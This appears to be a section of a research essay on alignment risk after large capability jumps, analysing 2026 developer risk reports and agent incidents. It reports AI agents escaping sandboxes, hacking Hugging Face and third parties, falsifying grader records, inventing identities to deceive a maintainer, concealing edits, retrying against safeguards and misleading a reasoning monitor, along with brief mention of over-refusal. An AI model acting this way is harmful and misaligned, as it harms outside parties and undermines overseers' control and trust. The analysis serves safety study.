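Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Mythos Preview in April, is the best public example of a developer reasoning about these questions after a large capability jump. Overall, it found that the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but higher than for previous models.

Anthropic lists five ways training could accidentally produce a misaligned model. Two of them, rewarding bad behaviour directly and rewarding some bad behaviour that then spreads into other kinds, should leave signs in the data from the later stages of training. The other three might leave none. The model may keep bad habits from pretraining, or deliberately produce good-looking data while reasoning in ways nobody can detect. The last is what Anthropic calls "proxy misalignment", in which a model learns the wrong lesson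 from data that look harmless one example at a time but are unbalanced as a whole. For instance, a model may refuse too many requests because its examples of refusing and complying were badly mixed. More seriously, rewarding a model for planning far ahead could in theory lead it to seek power after release, even if training had only rewarded good outcomes.

This category is broader than the capability-jump scenario's proxy goal, since a model can refuse too often without having any goal. But it includes the scenario's first two conditions, and Anthropic agrees that developers can't expect to catch it by watching training.

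Anthropic nevertheless expects proxy misalignment to be less severe than other kinds. It distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a misaligned agent is behind most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It puts proxy misalignment in the second group and sees no reason to expect such behaviour to be consistent, strategic or covert. The bad behaviour would cause serious harm only if the situation that triggered it also offered a good opportunity for damage, which Anthropic considers rare but possible. It limits this judgement to "current capability levels".

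That view is reasonable for scattered bad habits but fits a learned goal less well. A model with the learned goal of getting gold things pursues them all the time, including when it collects the coins its developers want, and only the harm depends on the situation. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that even perfect insight into a model's workings might not settle whether some of its reasoning counts as misaligned, because that can depend on how the reasoning generalizes. The lack of secrecy is reassuring if people have time to step in, but not if a single open act is enough to cause the harm. Both reassurances also depend on current capabilities, which a jump would change.

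The category already matters in practice. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, and Anthropic attributes this mainly to "accidental misgeneralization" of a kind it wouldn't expect to see directly in training.

### The continuity argument after a large jump

Anthropic also relied on a continuity argument, the inference that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier ones were. It believes that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models were too poor at keeping secrets to hide a coherent bad goal across so much use. Nobody saw signs of such a goal, so those models probably didn't have one, and the same development methods probably didn't give one to Mythos Preview. Anthropic still counted this argument as some evidence, but gave it less weight than before because the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier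 releases.

Anthropic made a similar concession about experiments in which its researchers tried to produce misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training didn't readily make models coherently or subtly misaligned, but the experiments used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which is much less capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the continuity argument weak and notes that Anthropic more or less admits this.

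The continuity argument has another problem besides the size of the jump. A clean record is evidence against a bad goal only to the extent that the goal would have shown itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an earlier model was a clumsy schemer, and that such a schemer would have given itself away 95% of the time. After a clean record, the chance that it was a schemer falls to about 0.6%. Now suppose there is instead a 10% chance that the model had a harmless proxy, which at its level of ability recommended the same actions as the intended goal. The record would have been clean with or without the proxy, so the chance stays at 10%. The continuity argument therefore does much more to rule out scheming than to rule out a harmless proxy, which is the starting point of the capability-jump scenario.

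Real proxies rarely match the intended goal so well. Millions of people use these models in odd situations, and some of those situations should reveal small conflicts, as tickling did for the smile-making AI. A long record of varied use without such conflicts is some evidence against a proxy, but only for situations and abilities like those in the record.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still uses the argument, giving experience with earlier models as its first reason for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in newer ones, including Mythos 5. One limitation it lists for this assessment is that abilities and behavioural tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

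### What the tests missed

Mythos Preview also shows how tests can miss behaviour that later appears in use. According to the model's system card, its progress in training concerned Anthropic enough that the company added a new step, keeping the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while only a small group tested it. The group ran about a dozen quick assessments, including replaying a week of real prompts from coding work and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. The model refused, even under pressure. The testers found no coherent bad goals and recommended going ahead, and Anthropic released the model internally on 24 February.

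The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while employees were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic later concluded that the testers hadn't put enough pressure on the model in the long tasks that concerned it most. Its automated tester, also a model, had trouble simulating very long sessions. The worst behaviours were also rare, so finding them would have taken very many sessions. The small test group exposed the model to fewer kinds of work, and the short deadline led people to look for the most blatant failures.

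Rarity alone could explain much of this. Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses in internal use. If such attempts occur once in 10,000 responses, testers need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

All versions of Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated a model's tendencies from its abilities. Anthropic nevertheless thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can endanger clients more, because people hire the guide for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly, its methods are harder to follow, and people trust it with more access and less supervision. In its risk update, Anthropic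 adds that it would probably consider a much more capable model with the same tendencies even riskier. This agrees with part of the capability-jump scenario, though Anthropic is describing occasional recklessness, not a lasting goal that brings the model into conflict with its overseers.

An exercise in the same risk update shows how added memory can cause a test to miss harmful behaviour. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's auditors failed to detect it, although they had caught misaligned models in all three earlier exercises of this kind. The company's monitoring of actual use did catch the harmful behaviour. Anthropic concludes that a model that behaves well under present conditions could start causing harm after "the introduction of a new tool or scaffold".

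Developers can also correct problems they find in use. Anthropic added training situations that penalized several of the reckless behaviours, and the final version did much better. The new situations gave no reward for finishing the task, so the model had no incentive to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. This supports the optimists, because the failures were visible and training reduced them. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* counts problems that developers can easily detect and train away among the easy ones, and argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out much harder ones.

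### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

AISI tested Mythos Preview and a later model, Opus 4.7, and found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It regards this as encouraging but not sufficient. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and all the models it tested could reliably distinguish these from real use when asked. Awareness of being tested matters less for the capability-jump scenario than for scheming, because a model that isn't hiding its goals has no reason to act differently in a test. But this awareness still makes a good result harder to interpret, since testers don't know whether the model is scheming.

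Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, criticized the reasoning in the risk update. It quotes Anthropic as concluding that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", and disputes the claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. But it doesn't think much depends on such assessments so far, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

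METR reached a similar position on the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess is that the claim is right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

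Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

Both sets of reviewers thus accept that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because of what the models couldn't do. That is a sound reason to deploy a particular model, but it can't apply to a much more capable successor, and it doesn't show in advance when it will stop being true. *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, makes a related point about goals. Mowshowitz is confident that Anthropic is right about this model's alignment, but doesn't think that passing all of these tests, even without trying to fool them, would mean things end well once such a model is capable enough.

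Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

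### Retesting and widening access in steps

Anthropic expects to redo its analysis for new training runs that could change its conclusions, which covers larger models. Developers should also test again after a large change in tools, memory or computation, because these changes don't require a new training run.

- **Tools:** the new test should include long tasks in which some restriction blocks the easiest route, since that is where Mythos Preview behaved worst.
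- **Memory:** testers should start from the files that agents have built up in real work. An agent that starts every test with an empty memory may never show what it does after its tenth session.
- **Computation:** they should test at the largest budget a customer can buy.

In each case it's worth measuring how often the model can defeat its restrictions when people ask it to, and separately, how often it tries when nobody has asked. A rise in its success rate on request is a warning even if it has not yet tried unasked.

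Widening access in steps gives developers a chance to see an open conflict while it is small. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, moving from a small test group to monitored internal use and then to selected partners. It discovered the problem during internal use. Each step should add only a few new options and last long enough for rare behaviour to show up, which a 24-hour window did not allow.

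Small steps aren't enough. In the worked example, lenient overseers lose most of the first confrontations, so if a developer waits for the model's first act of resistance, it may succeed. The early steps therefore belong where successful resistance would do no lasting harm, such as in an isolated copy of a company's systems, with backups that the model can't reach. Developers can then tighten the restrictions on the real systems before giving the model access to them.

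## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems, and in one test real people, while trying to complete tasks set by developers or testers. The obvious candidate for the proxy is finishing the task. In everyday work, this leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal of finishing the task within the limits people would want. The incidents fit the capability-jump scenario only if a model had learned this proxy, the proxy was tolerable in training, the model's ability later rose a lot, and the same goal then gave it reason to cause harm and resist correction.

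### Mythos Preview's reckless shortcuts

In the mildest case, which Anthropic reported in April, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task. Anthropic later gave the example of the model searching for users' credentials.

The first and third conditions plausibly hold here, since Anthropic blamed accidental misgeneralization and the model was much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. But because the model was new, nobody observed a single goal persisting through the jump in capability. The fourth condition is mostly unmet, because the company described recklessness rather than a fight over control.

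Less reassuringly, AISI, which is outside the company, found that when sabotage of safety research was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. A similar tendency to continue appeared in the summer, with worse results.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release can't be the main means of control, and that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring. Three months later, neither OpenAI nor AISI had monitoring that could stop their agents in time.

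### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software by exploiting a particular flaw in it. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on its production systems, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

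METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

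OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got those answers. They then looked for a general way to fool it.

According to METR, the agents cared more about passing than about doing the task. That makes them look more like Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker, the engineer who just likes good reviews, than his misgeneralized non-training-gamer. The match isn't exact, because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the group information.

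OpenAI's review of its training makes the second condition doubtful too. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. One agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It obtained the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The interface didn't allow this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded this kind of behaviour as well, and it became more common over the one run for which OpenAI shows the trend.

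If training rewards a pass by any route, a model that seeks a pass by any route has learned the goal that training rewarded. In Carlsmith's terms it is a training saint, and the fault is goal misspecification. The behaviour wasn't harmless during training either, but OpenAI hadn't noticed how much of it there was.

The incident provides more evidence about the third condition, because OpenAI ran the agents with different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Allowing more reasoning is the inference-compute route to greater capability. However, a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find a message board by accident, so better planning may not explain the trend.

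Much of the cheating came from impossible tasks, where an agent that won't give up has little else left to try. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On the fourth condition, the agents clearly did harm, but it is harder to say whether they resisted correction. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In early July the company had shut down and rebuilt a service that agents had compromised, and within days agents in new runs were misusing it again in other ways. OpenAI describes this as a by-product of trying to solve the test and doesn't report that any agent refused an order to stop. But agents that take over their developer's systems for the sake of a test score still weaken the developer's control.

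The agents also tried to deceive the automated grader by altering the records of their own work. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It also says the agents wrote quite openly about the deception in their reasoning and showed little sign of trying to mislead human reviewers. This behavior doesn't fit neatly into either scheming or open conflict, because a schemer would have hidden its plans from people and a model in purely open conflict would have had no use for a false record.

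People could see the conflict some time before it did serious damage. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the monitoring of models' reasoning that it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Ordinary instructions also had a large effect. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. This is hard to reconcile with a drive strong enough to override what people want. It fits better with a model that pursues its assignment as it understands it and had too little guidance about the limits.

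### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later that month, UK AISI ran hacking tests with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

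Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

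UK AISI says the agent did all this to solve the challenge, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This is fairly good evidence for the third condition, because the permission stayed the same while the models became able to do more with it, such as running several false identities at once. But the prompts were also faulty, so greater ability isn't the only possible explanation for what happened.

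Mythos 5 attempted serious harm, which meets half of the fourth condition. There's no sign of the other half, since no agent tried to break out of its sandbox (the sealed environment it ran in) or attack the institute's systems. But staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and an agent has little opportunity to resist when its run is ended.

#### The October replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked because it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise. They went back to just before it submitted the malicious code. A long-running agent periodically summarizes its own work so that it can continue, and they added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools so that it couldn't hurt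 anyone.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it attacked anyway. It attacked in every sample even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This makes an honest mistake about the maintainer an unlikely explanation for the attacks. It is also the closest thing to a test of correction in the AISI case, with mixed results. An explicit prohibition stopped the model in 22 of 25 samples, which one wouldn't expect of an agent determined to get its way. But the prohibition appeared in the model's own notes, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would usually come in instructions from people.

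Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

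They suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, this would be goal misgeneralization in roughly the original sense, because the model would keep its skills but lose its ethical restraint in a setting that its training covered poorly. They say checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

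### Anthropic's four other incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

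- **Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target partway through the exercise, went looking for it and broke into a third party's system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
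- **Claude Opus 4.7** confused its fictional target with a real company of almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- **An early version of Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, couldn't because of another configuration error, and then broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic at first said that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. In its fuller analysis, Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", a readiness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

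#### What the resampling experiments found

To study the bias, Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognize the real internet, so its mistake wasn't simply a lack of ability.

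The researchers also restarted the model at chosen points after changing what it had seen. In one test, they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real just before it committed to publishing the malicious software. The share of samples in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of samples.

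A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own steps came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7. An agent that weighed resistance against obedience would have no reason to obey an instruction now and disregard it three steps later. Although the damage is no smaller, the pattern looks more like forgetting, or like the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found in long tasks.

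Opus 4.7 already said that the company was real but assumed that the attack was allowed. It responded instead to evidence that it lacked permission. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of samples in which Opus 4.7 touched that system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the share to zero.

The internal model's decision to stop was partly luck. When researchers replayed that moment, it backed off in only 5.5% of samples. But when they told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within a few steps of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times. This willingness to quit suggests that finishing the task was not these models' overriding goal. Even if they treat an approved way of ending a task as just another way to finish it,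 the proxy is much less dangerous, since developers can easily provide one.

#### How the four cases fit

The incidents with Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 fit the scenario worst. Both models were older and weaker than Mythos 5, and the Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, before the jump in ability to Mythos Preview. So this kind of behaviour didn't require a large rise in ability, although Anthropic rates the Mythos 5 case as the most worrying.

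Mythos 5 meets the first condition better, partly because of how it was trained. Anthropic says many training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it's in one is usually right. In a simulation, "avoid harming people" and "avoid harming people unless this looks like a simulation" lead to the same actions, like the two goals in the gold-coin example. The two rules lead to different actions only when the model reaches the real internet and still treats it as simulated. This is an interpretation, since nobody has shown that Mythos 5 learned such a rule. Moving from a simulation to the internet is also a change of situation as much as a rise in ability.

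Even in training, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of reinforcement-learning episodes on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Many of these episodes came from faulty computer-use tasks that it couldn't complete as intended. The rate fell as training continued, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded the behaviour. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

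### Whether greater ability was to blame

Together, the incidents make a reasonable case for part of the scenario. Anthropic doesn't think they involve a new kind of misalignment. It had already seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, and says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences can be. It found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. That fits an ordinary proxy that became dangerous. The models also needed considerable skill to do what they did, in runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

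If capability were the main cause, however, more capable models should do this more often. Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In separate coding tasks, it measured how often each model tried to leave its sandbox without permission.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
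|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models. Its rate of harmful acts is well below that of Mythos 5 but above those of several older models, and it never tried to leave the sandbox. The figures therefore show that Mythos 5 is an outlier, and that harmful acts do not rise steadily with capability.

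Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did harm only after saying, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The newer models may behave better or worse in tests of this kind than they would elsewhere.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models doesn't extend to OpenAI's. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took part in such attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Whether conduct gets better or worse as models become more capable seems to depend on how a company trains them, as in the earlier comparison of the gpt-oss and Qwen3.6 families.

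The clearest evidence that training matters comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version of the model with some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and the tasks seemed to make the model lazy, a choice Anthropic now considers a mistake.

It has since trained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning on a wider range of such situations. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the retrained copy. Both later versions started from the midpoint model, so the difference between them probably comes from training rather than ability. This supports the optimists' claim that developers can correct a model at its new level of capability, at least once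 they know what to correct.

Another experiment points to flawed rewards as a cause. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight models in the table carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs. As with Pan and colleagues' traffic agents, a faulty reward and a capable learner are enough to produce this kind of harm. In the more troubling capability-jump scenario, the harm could occur even after training on a sound reward, but the incidents provide much less evidence for that.

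Missing safeguards and human error also played a large part. Every summer incident happened in a hacking test with protections switched off, and in all four of Anthropic's cases a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That is a good reason to think customers are unlikely to see similar incidents, but it is weaker evidence about the models' goals, because safeguards can prevent a harmful act without changing what the model was trying to do.

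### Deceiving outsiders and deceiving overseers

In the UK AISI case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to fool a software maintainer who had no authority over it. Its overseers were the institute's staff, who could read its reasoning and end its runs. UK AISI doesn't report any attempt to mislead them, so the invented identities alone don't show that the model was scheming against its overseers.

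The deception still counts against Carlsmith's hope that honesty could filter a model's plans, because Mythos 5 adopted a plan that consisted largely of lying. It may have made an exception because it had classed the maintainer as simulated, but a filter offers little protection if a model can switch it off by reclassifying people.

None of the incidents shows a model fighting its overseers to keep its goal or stay in operation. In Anthropic's analysis, the behavior closest to defiance appeared when researchers tested how an automated safeguard would have handled the Mythos 5 incident. The safeguard would have refused 66% of the model's actions. After a refusal, the model often tried something similar and was refused again. Anthropic saw only fairly simple variations and no sophisticated attack on the safeguard.

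There are also slight hints that Mythos 5 wasn't entirely candid. When researchers asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. That rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest and regards the effect as small.

A model's self-justification can defeat oversight even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's monitors reads transcripts after the fact, including the model's reasoning. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only what the model had read and done, without its reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.
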